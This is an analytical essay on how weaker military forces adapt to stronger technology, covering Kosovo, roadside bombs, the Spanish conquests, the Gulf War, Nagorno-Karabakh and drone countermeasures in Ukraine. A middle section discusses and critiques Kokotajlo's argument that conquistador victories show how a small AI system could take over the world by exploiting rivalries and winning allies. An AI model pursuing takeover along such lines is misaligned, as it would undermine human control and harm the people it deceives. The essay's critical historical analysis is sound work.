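NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 with the declared aim of stopping violence by Serbian forces against Albanians in Kosovo. It had stealth bombers, guided weapons and reconnaissance drones, while Yugoslav air defenders had Soviet missile systems, including the SA-3, which dated from 1961.

A radar-guided missile battery exposed itself to attack when it switched on its radar, because NATO aircraft carried HARMs, missiles that home on radar emissions. According to McLaughlin's *Hostile Airspace*, a US Air Force history office account, the Serbs limited this danger by spreading out their batteries, letting battalion commanders decide when to shoot, and using their radars only in short bursts. Short bursts were enough because NATO aircraft flew along known paths. On the third night, an SA-3 battery shot down an F-117, a stealth aircraft designed to be hard to detect by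 radar.

The battery's commander, Zoltan Dani, had prepared long before the war, according to Sandboxx's *F-35 pilot explains how an F-117 was shot down in 1999*. Dani had seen Israel destroy 29 of 30 Syrian missile sites in under two hours in 1982 and concluded that a battery had to move to survive. The SA-3 was meant to stay in one place, but Dani trained the crew to pack it onto trucks in less than 90 minutes. If the account is right, the adaptation took many years, nearly all of them in peacetime.

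Radar discipline made the batteries less effective, because a battery with its radar off can rarely hit anything. NATO lost only two aircraft to enemy fire, and rescuers recovered both pilots. But the batteries remained a threat. NATO fired 743 HARMs, kept most of its aircraft above 15,000 feet, and by McLaughlin's account faced as many missiles on the last day as on the first.

Yugoslav ground forces were even harder to hit. *Disjointed War*, a RAND study of the campaign, describes tanks and guns that were hidden under trees and in villages and often moved before an attack could arrive. Clouds covered at least half the sky 72 percent of the time, and pilots had to identify every target positively to avoid killing the people they had come to protect. A NATO pilot writing for NDU Press (2019) recalled Serbian forces driving civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules forbade pilots to attack. The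 pilot also saw more and more decoys as the war went on. *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato*, an article in The Independent, reports that its journalist drove 400 miles through heavily bombed areas and saw only seven damaged, destroyed or abandoned trucks and jeeps.

At the end of the 78-day campaign, the Pentagon claimed heavy losses among these forces. Later counts were much lower, as the figures in *Disjointed War* show:

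| Count | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO review, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Wrecks that a survey team found on the ground | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Fall in Yugoslavia's declared holdings during 1999 | 9 | 20 | 15 |

The first two rows count self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air, as tanks. The survey team found 12 wrecked self-propelled guns, and including them brings its count to 26, which is the number to compare with NATO's 93. Yugoslavia's declarations are weak evidence because the government had reason to conceal losses and could have bought or repaired equipment during the year.

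A breakdown in The Independent shows where the gap comes from. Pilots reported 181 strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. NATO's reviewers counted 26 wrecks, accepted another 67 strikes on other evidence, rejected 19 as duplicates and nine as hits on decoys, and could not confirm 60. By NATO's count, then, decoys accounted for only 5 percent of the reported strikes, and the dispute is mainly about the 67 accepted without a wreck.

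Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) defends the count of 93 tank kills. Each kill needed support from at least one source besides the pilot's report, such as cockpit video, satellite images or a forward air controller, and the Serbs had up to three months to haul away damaged vehicles before anyone inspected the sites. *Disjointed War* doubts that they did so, because the survey team found no drag marks and the Yugoslav army had few heavy transporters and little reason to risk them for scrap under constant air attack. The units that drove out of Kosovo in June also looked fit to fight. Critics added in letters to the magazine that the reviewers had made a case for only 77 tanks, and reached 93 by reclassifying 16 strikes as separate kills.

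The RAND account is more convincing, mainly because it explains the missing wrecks without assuming a large salvage operation that nobody observed. Bombs that missed by a few metres, or broke a track that a crew could mend, would leave no wreck. But Yugoslav claims deserve no more trust than NATO's, because the army commander who admitted losing only a handful of tanks also claimed that 47 NATO aircraft had been shot down.

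General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, argued that the strikes had worked by keeping Yugoslav equipment hidden and ineffective. This may be partly true, but Yugoslav forces in Kosovo more than tripled in number during the bombing and expelled Albanians on a large scale in April with little hindrance. An army gives up little by hiding from aircraft when no strong ground force compels it to come out. When the Albanian guerrillas of the Kosovo Liberation Army attacked with support from B-52 bombers, Yugoslav troops drove them back nearly to their starting point. Searchers later found no destroyed equipment in the area.

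NATO also turned to targets that could not be hidden, cutting bridges and power lines and destroying 65 percent of Yugoslavia's capacity to make ammunition. On 3 June 1999 Yugoslavia accepted NATO's terms and agreed to leave Kosovo. Analysts disagree about how much the bombing, the growing prospect of a ground invasion and the loss of Russian support each contributed to that decision. Under any of these explanations, concealment saved the tanks but did not deny NATO its objective.

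### Roadside bombs

In Iraq and Afghanistan, insurgents could not win open battles against American troops, so they hid cheap improvised explosive devices (IEDs) beside roads and set them off from a distance, often by radio. The United States responded with jammers, which flood chosen radio frequencies with competing signals to keep the bombs from receiving the command to explode. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Calming the IED Storm*, American troops entered Afghanistan in 2001 with only a few short-range jammers, and by late 2002 the Navy had developed a better one, the Acorn.

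A jammer protects only against the frequencies it covers, and insurgents could choose among mobile phones, two-way radios and garage-door openers, so the Army made it easier to add frequencies to its newer jammers. Insurgents also used triggers that needed no radio. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2011) reports that by 2011 bombers were setting off most of the bombs by hand through a wire, and that more of them were killed because they had to stay close. Pressure plates let the bomber leave, but they also blew up civilian cars, which reduced support for the Taliban. StrategyPage considers the jammers a success because they forced the enemy into worse methods, but they did not stop the bombing.

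The bombers were organised to change quickly. The Congressional Research Service describes cells of six to eight people in Iraq, often including someone to film the explosion, that advertised on the internet and hired themselves out to larger insurgent groups. Investigators traced the serial numbers of some infrared triggers to bulk orders by Iran, so this low-tech campaign depended partly on a state's purchasing power.

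The United States spent far more on countering improvised bombs than its adversaries spent on making them. Mother Jones' *Battling the Low-Tech Boom* (2009) found in Pentagon documents that the Joint IED Defeat Organization and its predecessors had spent $14 billion since 2003, including $2.3 billion on devices to block simple triggers. Improvised bombs nevertheless accounted for more than 70 percent of American combat casualties in Iraq and half of those in Afghanistan. From 2007 the United States spent another $50 billion on vehicles built to withstand the blasts.

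IEDs became less effective. StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2011) reports that it took about five bombs to cause one coalition casualty in Iraq in 2006 and nine in 2008. War on the Rocks' *How the IED Won* reports a larger increase in Iraq, from five to 20, and credits armour and jammers for it. The share of bombs that troops found and cleared before they exploded also rose, from 40 percent in the first months of the wars to 60 percent by the end of 2011.

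Insurgents could have cancelled those gains by planting more, cheaper bombs, because casualties depend on the number of bombs as well as the harm each does. For example, if insurgents plant 1,000 bombs a month and cause one casualty for every five bombs, 200 people are hurt. If armour raises the figure to 20 bombs per casualty but insurgents plant 4,000 bombs a month, 200 people are still hurt, even though the defender has paid for the armour.

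In Iraq the number of bombs instead fell steeply from June 2007, six months into an increase in American troop numbers and in the same month that Sunni tribesmen began working with American forces against the insurgents. War on the Rocks concludes that technical measures helped but that the trend reversed only with gains against the insurgency itself. Improvement in Afghanistan came much later. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reports that the Joint IED Defeat Organization similarly shifted about half its money from blocking bombs to breaking up the groups behind them and training allies.

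The bombs kept every road dangerous for years and made staying harder to justify, though they never defeated American forces in battle or stopped them from moving. A government with limited aims may leave once staying becomes too hard to justify, as Mack argued about colonial wars, so the bombs did the most harm to an opponent that could leave.

### False signatures and late discovery

Igloo White and the air patrols over Kosovo identified targets by their signatures, detectable traces such as engine noise, vibration or the outline of a tank seen from nearly three miles up. Faking or hiding a signature usually costs much less than building or losing whatever produces it. A dummy gun costs less than the bomb that destroys it, and a radar that is switched off gives a missile no emissions to follow. Both sides in Ukraine have used decoys and jamming to exploit the same reliance on signatures.

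Deception can go undetected because attackers often use the same means to choose targets and to assess the results. A pilot who mistakes a dummy for a tank will probably also report destroying a tank. In Kosovo, inspectors could check on the ground only after Yugoslav forces had left, and in Laos the Americans never controlled enough of the Ho Chi Minh Trail to count the wrecked trucks. When a jammer failed to stop a roadside bomb, however, the bomb exploded and the soldiers nearby knew at once. This may be why the Americans improved steadily against roadside bombs but overestimated their success against trucks for years. Three cases are too few to confirm this explanation.

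Better analysis would have helped with part of the problem. Officers and officials at the time saw that the number of trucks claimed did not fit the number thought to exist, but their doubts did not change the campaign. A planning system that acted on such contradictions, whether human or AI, might have corrected the estimates within months, but it could not have counted trucks on roads that had no sensors. Sturdevant thought that detecting the 1972 build-up would have taken many more sensors, more scouting on the ground and a larger staff, and that the lives and money required made this impossible in Laos. This would be much less of an obstacle for a side that could make millions of sensors cheaply.

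The weaker sides also relied on limits their opponents set for themselves. Washington kept American ground troops out of Laos and did not mine North Vietnam's harbours until 1972, and Yugoslav soldiers hid in villages because NATO would not flatten them. An attacker willing to kill everyone in the area would not need to tell a real tank from a wooden one. North Vietnam also had help from the Soviet Union, China and other allies, which supplied its trucks and paid to replace them.

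## Cases in which the stronger technology won quickly

In Laos, Kosovo and Iraq, the weaker side had weeks or years to learn. Other opponents had less time or used it badly, and some lost an army in a morning or an empire in two years. If adaptation can defeat a capability lead, its failure in these wars needs an explanation.

### Small expeditions against large empires

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues from three early sixteenth-century conquests that a small AI system could take over the world without god-like technology.

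In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him until the inhabitants drove the Spaniards out in the summer of 1520. In May 1521 he returned and attacked with about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 boats and at least 80,000 native allies, and the city surrendered that August.

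Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and at the end of a civil war. He met the emperor, Atahualpa, under a promise of peace, ambushed his retinue and took him prisoner. For months Pizarro gave orders through him. He then killed Atahualpa and took the capital, Cuzco, with help from some Inca generals.

Between 1506 and 1513, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean, hoping to control its trade. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did.

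Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' technology was better than their opponents' but far from overwhelming, since armoured men still died and guns were slow and short of ammunition. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico, so he credits much of the success to strategy and diplomacy, which the Europeans had practised in earlier conquests in the Canary Islands and along the African coast.

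However, according to Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021), fewer than 1 percent of the besiegers of Tenochtitlán were Spaniards. Most were Nahuas, the main people of central Mexico, who had been Aztec subjects. Most fighters on both sides therefore carried similar weapons.

The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), by the archaeologist David Carballo, describes how the Tlaxcalans first fought Cortés and then gave him tens of thousands of warriors, food and a refuge. The Tlaxcalans were used to empires that taxed their subjects and otherwise left them alone, so they misjudged what a Spanish victory would bring.

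Steel weapons still mattered in the Spanish conquests. A book excerpt on the blog Far Outliers (2012) argues that they let the Spaniards hold out until native allies could rescue them and epidemics disrupted the defence. It also reports that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones. Kokotajlo denies that the conquistadors had many failures and a few successes, though in a later talk he estimated that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered the Americas, found little and starved. He replies that the two biggest empires both fell. That is a fair point about empires, but counting only the conquests makes small expeditions look more dangerous than they were.

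In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), the historian Camilla Townsend gives technology a larger role than Kokotajlo does, because she includes ships, navigation, horses and printing. She finds little evidence that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods, and argues that they recognised the technological gap at once and responded intelligently. Ships brought the Spaniards reinforcements from places the Aztecs could not reach. Before Cortés destroyed his own ships, his men saved the sails, rope, nails and cannon, according to a historian quoted in the University of Kansas' *‘Conquest of Mexico’ chronicles complex history of Spanish contact with New World*. Spanish shipwrights reused such fittings in the 13 boats that helped cut off Tenochtitlan's supplies.

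Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* recounts that smallpox also weakened the defenders and killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac. Kokotajlo at first accepted critics' objections about disease and limited the argument to "times of chaos & disruption", then dropped that limit after reading three histories. Afonso is the best evidence for dropping it, because he had no epidemic to help him. But he wanted ports and did not try to rule the empires behind them. He was also less successful than Kokotajlo suggests. He lost Goa within months of capturing it in 1510 and had to retake it, and his failure to capture Aden in 1513 left rival merchants a route through the Red Sea.

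The conquest of Mexico also continued after its capital fell, with Spaniards and their native allies fighting in and around the former empire for another 26 years.

Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes conquest as persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing allies for the next battle. This explanation fits the historians' accounts better than one based on superior weapons. It also makes the three cases weaker evidence about technology and stronger evidence about how a newcomer can exploit other people's quarrels.

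### Why the Incas adapted too late

The Incas did find ways to counter Spanish methods. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet emperor, escaped and besieged Cuzco with a huge army. His soldiers ambushed Spanish columns in narrow gorges, where horses could not charge, and rolled boulders down on them. They dug pits to trip horses, and at Ollantaytambo they flooded the plain, which bogged down the cavalry. They also fought with captured swords and horses. According to Kokotajlo, they wiped out four columns of reinforcements.

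The Incas failed to retake Cuzco. The gorges that made the ambushes possible lay outside the city, and near it the Incas faced cavalry on more open ground. Many of the besiegers were farmers who had to go home to plant. The Spaniards also had thousands of native auxiliaries, and more Spaniards kept arriving by sea. Manco retreated to the forested mountains of Vilcabamba, where a small Inca state survived until 1572.

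Manco's uprising began more than three years after the Spanish captured Atahualpa. If the Incas had used the same ambushes in 1532, they would have faced 168 men with no capital, no puppet ruler and few local allies. By 1536 they had to destroy an established regime, which was much harder than stopping an expedition on the road.

### Omdurman and Adwa

At Omdurman, in Sudan, on 2 September 1898, General Herbert Kitchener commanded about 25,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers with machine guns, modern artillery and gunboats on the Nile. They faced about 50,000 men from the army of the Mahdist state, an Islamic government that had expelled the Egyptians in the 1880s. Some of the Mahdists had rifles, mostly old ones, but many carried swords and spears. They charged across open ground in daylight. By early afternoon more than 10,000 of them were dead, and Kitchener had lost fewer than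 50 men.

On 1 March 1896, an Italian army of fewer than 18,000 men attacked about 100,000 Ethiopians under Emperor Menelik II at Adwa. Menelik had spent years acquiring modern rifles and artillery from European suppliers, including Italy, and most of his soldiers had firearms. The Italian columns lost touch with one another while marching through the mountains at night, and the Ethiopians defeated them separately. Italy lost about 6,000 men killed and several thousand captured, and recognised Ethiopia's independence the same year.

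The rifles explain only part of the difference. Menelik had a larger numerical advantage than the Mahdists, the Italians blundered, and the Mahdist commander chose a daylight attack after his officers had discussed attacking at night. But without modern rifles, the Ethiopians would probably have had to get as close to their enemy as the Mahdists tried to get.

Buying weapons closed the gap only temporarily because Ethiopia could not make its own. In October 1935 Italy invaded again with aircraft, tanks and poison gas. Ethiopia had almost no air force or arms industry, and embargoes made it harder to buy weapons abroad. Italian troops entered the capital seven months later.

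### The Gulf War and the cost of mistakes

The 1991 war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait is the usual modern example of technological dominance. In about six weeks, 795,000 coalition troops defeated an Iraqi army of hundreds of thousands, and only 240 of the coalition troops died. Biddle (1996) calculates in *Victory Misunderstood* that this death rate, fewer than one per 3,000 soldiers, was less than a tenth of Israel's in its rapid victory of 1967.

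Biddle rejects the idea that bombing had beaten the Iraqis before the ground attack. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the air campaign, and at least 600 of them belonged to units that fought back. Better tanks cannot explain everything, since US Marines with tanks from the 1960s lost fewer of them than the Army did with its newest model. At the Army's training centre in California, units with that model almost always lost mock battles to a skilled opposing force simulating troops with Soviet-designed T-72s, Iraq's best tank. Poor Iraqi skill is not a sufficient explanation either, because earlier armies had fought equally badly without such lopsided results.

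Biddle argues that advanced weapons made ordinary mistakes catastrophic, a claim that anticipates the argument of *Military Power*. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, heaped sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The heaps could not stop a shell, and they made the tanks easy to spot on a flat desert. The Guard's forward observers also failed to warn of the American advance. After weeks of bombing, crews had learned to leave their tanks and shelter when they heard explosions, so many tanks stood empty when the ground attack began. At 73 Easting, a battle named after a map line, American cavalry destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire.

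In that battle, thermal sights, which detect heat, let American crews see through a sandstorm. Researchers rebuilt the battle in a computer simulation with roughly 70 attacking vehicles, then changed the Iraqi errors and the American technology.

| Iraqi errors that remained | American advantages that remained | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed positions and no warning, as in the real battle | Thermal sights and control of the air | 2 |
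| No warning | Thermal sights and control of the air | 5 |
| Exposed positions | Thermal sights and control of the air | About 2 |
| None | Thermal sights and control of the air | Almost 50 |
| Exposed positions | Control of the air | 39 |
| Exposed positions and no warning | Control of the air | 16 |
| Exposed positions and no warning | Neither | 40 |

Properly dug-in tanks stay below ground until their crews see a target, so attackers cannot find them with thermal sights at long range and the two sides meet at short range. Warning the crews gives them time to get back into their tanks, and neither countermeasure needs advanced equipment.

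In the simulation, correcting two Iraqi errors with shovels and a radio message raised American losses about 25-fold, but correcting only one achieved almost nothing. An army that improved one habit at a time would therefore have seen little benefit until it had fixed both, and real Iraqi units had many more faults than these two. When the simulated attackers had less technology, the defenders could get away with more errors. If this pattern holds generally, a larger technological lead leaves the weaker side less room to learn by trial and error.

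American skill mattered too. In another run, the attackers arrived strung out instead of in a tight formation and lost more than 25 vehicles, even though the Iraqis made both errors.

The political scientist Daryl Press disagreed, arguing that technology and skill were each enough to produce a one-sided victory. Press pointed to Marines with older equipment who beat an Iraqi counterattack, and to a battle at Wadi al-Batin where American tanks seemed nearly invulnerable at close range. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, replied that the Marines had been defending, which usually brings fewer losses than attacking. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 T-72s scored no more than about 11 hits, but shots to the side or rear still knocked out four of the newest American tanks.

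Biddle explains the low coalition losses better than Press does, but Press may still be right that the coalition would have won anyway. A skilled Iraqi defence might have inflicted enough losses to make the coalition stop fighting, or it might only have increased the losses the coalition took in winning. The simulation covers one battle, which is not enough to determine which would have happened.

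### Iraq in 2003

The 2003 invasion of Iraq went faster than its critics had feared, although the force was less than half the size of the 1991 coalition. American troops crossed the border on 20 March and controlled central Baghdad by 9 April. When President George W. Bush declared major combat over on 1 May, fewer than 200 American and British troops had died. Twelve years of sanctions had weakened the Iraqi army, and many units dissolved without fighting. Irregular fighters in civilian clothes attacked supply convoys, which delayed the advance but did not stop it.

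An insurgency followed. In May the occupation authority disbanded the Iraqi army, leaving hundreds of thousands of men with military training and no pay, while much of the old army's ammunition was unguarded. More than 4,000 American troops died between then and the withdrawal in 2011, many from roadside bombs.

The insurgents denied the United States a quick, cheap occupation, but they did not reverse the invasion, and Saddam Hussein never regained power. The American technological lead was enough to remove a government in three weeks but was much less useful for choosing what came afterwards.

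### Nagorno-Karabakh

On 27 September 2020 Azerbaijan attacked Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that is legally part of Azerbaijan but that Armenians had controlled since the 1990s. After 44 days Armenia accepted a truce and gave up much of the territory. Azerbaijan's videos of drones destroying tanks persuaded many observers that drones had won the war.

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) compares the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war with the conflicts in Libya and Syria, where air defences had shot down some of the same drones. It describes air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding, in which the winner needs skilled crews, radar, jamming and artillery as well as drones. It argues that drones did not help the weaker side catch up. Azerbaijan spent $2.2 billion on defence in 2020, against Armenia's $638 million, and Turkey supplied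 Azerbaijan with equipment, advice and skilled operators.

Azerbaijan converted old An-2 biplanes to fly by remote control and sent them over the front as bait. Armenian air-defense crews revealed their positions when they switched on their radars, and Azerbaijan destroyed the batteries with missiles and exploding drones. Here the side with the better technology used decoys, as Yugoslavia had against NATO.

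Armenia had reason to think it could already counter Azerbaijan's drones. After a skirmish in July 2020, an Armenian general boasted that the army had shot down more than a dozen Israeli-made strike drones. Hecht (2022), in *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War*, notes that Azerbaijan's only change before the war began in late September was to add the Turkish TB2, which could fire from up to eight kilometres away. Armenia's defences were inadequate against it because most of the short-range missiles could not reach that far against a drone, and most of the larger ones could not pick out so small a target. Armenia apparently had only six Tor launchers, the one type that threatened the TB2.

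Better countermeasures arrived during the war but could not change its result. Russian-made jammers disrupted the drones for only four days, according to *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS. Other air defences probably shot down a few drones, but these defences arrived late and in small numbers, and were vulnerable to attack.

Researchers disagree about whether simpler methods would have helped Armenia. Calcara and colleagues fault Armenian troops for moving in large groups by day, with little dispersion or camouflage. Hecht replies that much of the ground had no cover, that the drones' cameras found equipment hidden in woods and under nets, and that troops who stay hidden cannot reinforce anyone. Both are probably partly right, since bunching together in the open made the losses worse, but hiding would not have let Armenia supply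 its front line under constant observation.

The loss figures suggest that drones did not make the victory easy. At least 2,900 Azerbaijani soldiers died, against nearly 4,000 Armenians dead or missing. Drones accounted for about 75 percent of the destroyed Armenian equipment in photographs and videos collected by independent researchers, but Azerbaijan released much of this footage and showed only successes. Fog kept drones from flying during the decisive battle. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers marched for five days through forests and ravines, climbed the cliffs below the town of Shusha and took it in street fighting. Hecht concludes that Azerbaijan could not have won as it did without drones, but that drones did not win the war by themselves.

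### When adaptation fails

Four conditions recur in these defeats. The most common is that the war ends before the weaker side can adapt. How long adapting takes depends on the countermeasure. In early 2020, Turkish forces near Idlib, Syria, used drones and tracked Syrian soldiers by their phones. Syrian troops then switched from mobile phones to paper messages, and Calcara and colleagues report that Turkey abruptly lost its advantage. Hecht puts the Syrian recovery at one or two days. By contrast, teaching an army to dig in, post observers and coordinate its artillery takes years, and the main ground campaign of the 1991 Gulf War lasted about 100 hours. Armenia needed more missile launchers and trained crews, which it could not get during its 44-day war with Azerbaijan in 2020.

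The second condition is the loss of central command. Pizarro paralysed Inca armies by holding their emperor captive, and bombing crippled Iraq's command network in 1991 before the ground attack. Attacking the leadership works best against a state that depends on central control. The Maya of Yucatán and Guatemala had many rulers, and the last independent Maya kingdom fell only in 1697. Iraqi insurgents after 2003 worked in small groups that no single strike could disable, though such groups also find it harder to build anything large, such as an air defence network. Even in an empire, losing a leader does not always end resistance. The Aztecs resisted more strongly under Cuauhtémoc, their last emperor, than under Moctezuma.

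Some countermeasures also need an industry that the weaker side lacks. Manco Inca could use captured swords but could not make steel, and Ethiopia could import rifles in the 1890s but could not produce aircraft in the 1930s. Imports help only while someone is willing to sell and there is time to deliver. *Military lessons of Nagorno-Karabakh conflict* (2020) quotes the military analyst Michael Kofman as saying that drones were spreading much faster than the specialised defences against them. Digging in and sending messages on paper require no such industry, but they cannot shoot down aircraft or drones.

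Finally, allies can defect. Tenochtitlan's neighbours supplied most of the army that destroyed it. The Italians had hoped that rival Ethiopian rulers would abandon Menelik, but the rulers fought beside him at Adwa. Armenia kept its own forces together but received little outside help, while Turkey supported Azerbaijan throughout.

Defection can also reverse quickly. At the end of June 1521, the defenders of Tenochtitlan killed more than a dozen Spaniards in one battle and captured 68, about a tenth of the company. After this visible defeat, tens of thousands of Cortés's allies went home, and for a few weeks he was missing far more fighters than the Aztecs had killed. The Aztecs were too weak by then to take advantage. The allies came back in July, when hunger, disease and street fighting had pushed the defenders into one corner of the island.

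## The pace of countermeasures in the war in Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia have had almost five years to adapt since the full-scale invasion of February 2022, compared with Armenia's 44 days in 2020. No other recent war offers so full a record of two armies countering each other's inventions. Russia is the stronger side, with more than three times Ukraine's population and a larger arms industry. Ukraine is not entirely low-tech, because Western governments have given it guided missiles, air defences and intelligence, but much of its defence relies on cheap drones that soldiers modify close to the front.

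### From radio control to interceptor drones

Expensive drones were the first to fail. Ukraine began the war with the Turkish TB2, which had served Azerbaijan well in 2020 and destroyed many Russian vehicles in the first weeks. Once Russia had medium-range air defences in place, Ukraine lost almost all its TB2s within months, according to Meduza's *How drones change everything and nothing* (2025).

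Both armies then turned to small attack drones called FPVs ("first-person view"), whose pilots wear goggles that show the drone's camera feed. FPVs began as racing drones and cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian volunteers were adapting them for combat in 2022. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) describes Russia as badly unprepared for drones when it entered the war. Russia caught up in roughly a year and was using FPVs in large numbers by late 2023.

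An FPV pilot steers the drone and receives its video by radio, so jamming either signal can defeat it. Russia had spent years preparing for electronic warfare, and during 2023 jammers spread on both sides from specialist units to individual vehicles and trenches. Drone makers moved to frequencies that the jammers did not cover, jammer makers widened their coverage, and the drone makers moved again. American troops and Iraqi bombers had gone through a similar cycle with roadside bombs. Neither army announced these changes, so they are hard to date individually. But changing frequency needs only a new part or new software, so it can plausibly be done in weeks.

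In 2024 Russian soldiers began to steer FPVs through a hair-thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone, which leaves no radio link to jam. *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) credits Russia with the first use and notes that wire-guided weapons are an old idea. The first of these drones appeared in the spring, and from August Russia used many of them against the Ukrainian force that had entered its Kursk region. Ukraine did not have its own in quantity until 2025. Copying therefore took most of a year, and in the meantime the Russian drones made the supply roads behind the Ukrainian front much harder to defend.

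Another way to counter jamming is to let the drone finish the flight without the pilot. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and software then tracks the target's shape in the camera image and steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming is usually heaviest. Clark's *US Military Will Need More, Not Less, Access to Electromagnetic Spectrum* reports that both armies now use onboard cameras or radar for guidance, sometimes combined with a cable. Both were trying such guidance in combat by 2024, too close together to say clearly which was first.

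Jammers cannot stop a drone controlled by cable and do little against one that steers itself, so soldiers went back to physical barriers. Crews had welded cages over tank turrets from the start of the war. Early in 2025 Russian engineers built a tunnel of nets over a supply road near Bakhmut. Ukraine put nets over some of its own roads that year, six months to a year after it first faced fibre-optic drones in large numbers. Justin Bronk, an air power analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, writes in the institute's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'* that by 2025 netting, bar armour, padding and small jammers were everywhere on Russian vehicles and positions.

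A separate contest developed over long-range drones. In autumn 2022 Russia began launching Shaheds, Iranian-designed propeller drones that fly hundreds of kilometres and explode on a target. Ukraine then had few ways to stop them, according to NAE's *How Ukraine's front line became laboratory for drone innovation*. Its cheap answer was to detect them by sound and shoot them down with heavy machine guns. In The Canadian Press' *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (2026), Janis Kazocins, a former national security adviser to Latvia's president, says Russia responded by flying the drones 400 metres higher, out of the guns' range. By July 2025 Russia was launching more Shaheds and a higher percentage were getting through, according to testimony published by FDD (2025), a Washington research institute.

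Ukraine next turned to interceptors, small, fast drones that chase Shaheds and destroy them in flight. They came into wide use in the second half of 2025, nearly three years after the first Shaheds. Russia responded much faster. In November 2025 General Marc Le Bouil, who commands French air defence, told French deputies that Shaheds in Ukraine now had rear-facing cameras to deal with interceptors, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 17* (2025). The Lowy Institute's *Dispatch from Ukraine* adds that Russia flew the drones higher, painted them to be harder to spot, and enabled them to detect an interceptor and swerve. Russian specialists had studied the new Ukrainian equipment in videos on social media.

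The countermeasures that took weeks, or little more, changed a detail of an existing method, such as a frequency or a flight height. New methods took much longer to find or copy. Russia had large numbers of fibre-optic drones several months before Ukraine did, and it had used Shaheds for almost three years before Ukraine had many interceptors.

### Where the six-week figure comes from

The most quoted measure of this pace is an average of six weeks from the appearance of a new technology to an effective countermeasure. The Canadian Press credited the figure in October 2026 to a French parliamentary committee. The committee's report, *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle* (Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc, 2026), is a French Senate document of 7 July 2026. Its main text attributes the figure to the French armed forces staff, who describe the delay as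 "of the order of" six weeks. The report does not list the innovations, date them or explain how the delay was calculated.

The staff's figure is also the time until an innovation either spreads or meets a countermeasure, which are two different things. The senators' summary and its English version, *The Drone War* (2026), leave out the spreading and turn the rough figure into an average, and The Canadian Press' wording matches theirs. The number was already circulating among French officers. Le Bouil had told the deputies eight months earlier that the average for drone technology was "of the order of" six weeks, also without giving a method. The figure is best treated as a rounded staff estimate.

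Other published estimates range from two weeks to about seven months. The Strategist, an Australian defence institute's website, tracks how long new battlefield technology stayed in service. CEPA, a Washington policy institute, quotes the drone specialist Samuel Bendett and the war correspondent David Kirichenko. Theatrum Belli's *Drones, épine dorsale des guerres contemporaines* summarises a European Parliament report, and Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) quotes a statement to the US Congress by Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute.

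| Source | What the estimate times | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Patt, quoted by Isegoria | Peak performance before countermeasures emerge | About 2 weeks |
| French armed forces staff | Time until an innovation spreads or meets a countermeasure | About 6 weeks |
| Bendett, quoted by CEPA | Cycle of new drones and new defences | 2 weeks to 3 months |
| Kirichenko, quoted by CEPA | Cycle of adaptation and countermeasure | Usually a few months, sometimes weeks |
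| European Parliament report | Ukrainian innovation cycles | 3 to 6 months |
| The Strategist | Service life before replacement | 7 months in 2022, 3 to 4 months in 2024, 4 to 6 weeks in early 2025 |

The estimates differ in large part because they measure different intervals. A weapon can begin to lose its effect after two weeks, face a proper countermeasure after six, and be replaced after several months. Only The Strategist's series shows a trend, with service life falling roughly sixfold in three years. An army may also retire a drone because its own engineers have built a better one, so a short service life does not prove that the enemy adapts quickly.

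### Satellite-guided weapons under jamming

The clearest figures on the effect of a countermeasure are for Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by GPS. Patt told Congress in March 2024 that 70 percent of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but 6 percent did six weeks later, because Russia had adapted its jammers. At those rates, a crew that had needed one or two shells for a hit would then need about 17.

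The size of that fall is better established than its speed. A press report copied into an aviation forum, *Ukraine War Thread Part 2*, quotes Patt telling Congress that the fall took "a matter of a few months". A Washington Post report based on confidential Ukrainian assessments, reprinted by the Sun Journal, also describes a decline over months, to below 10 percent. Ukraine abandoned the shells in 2023.

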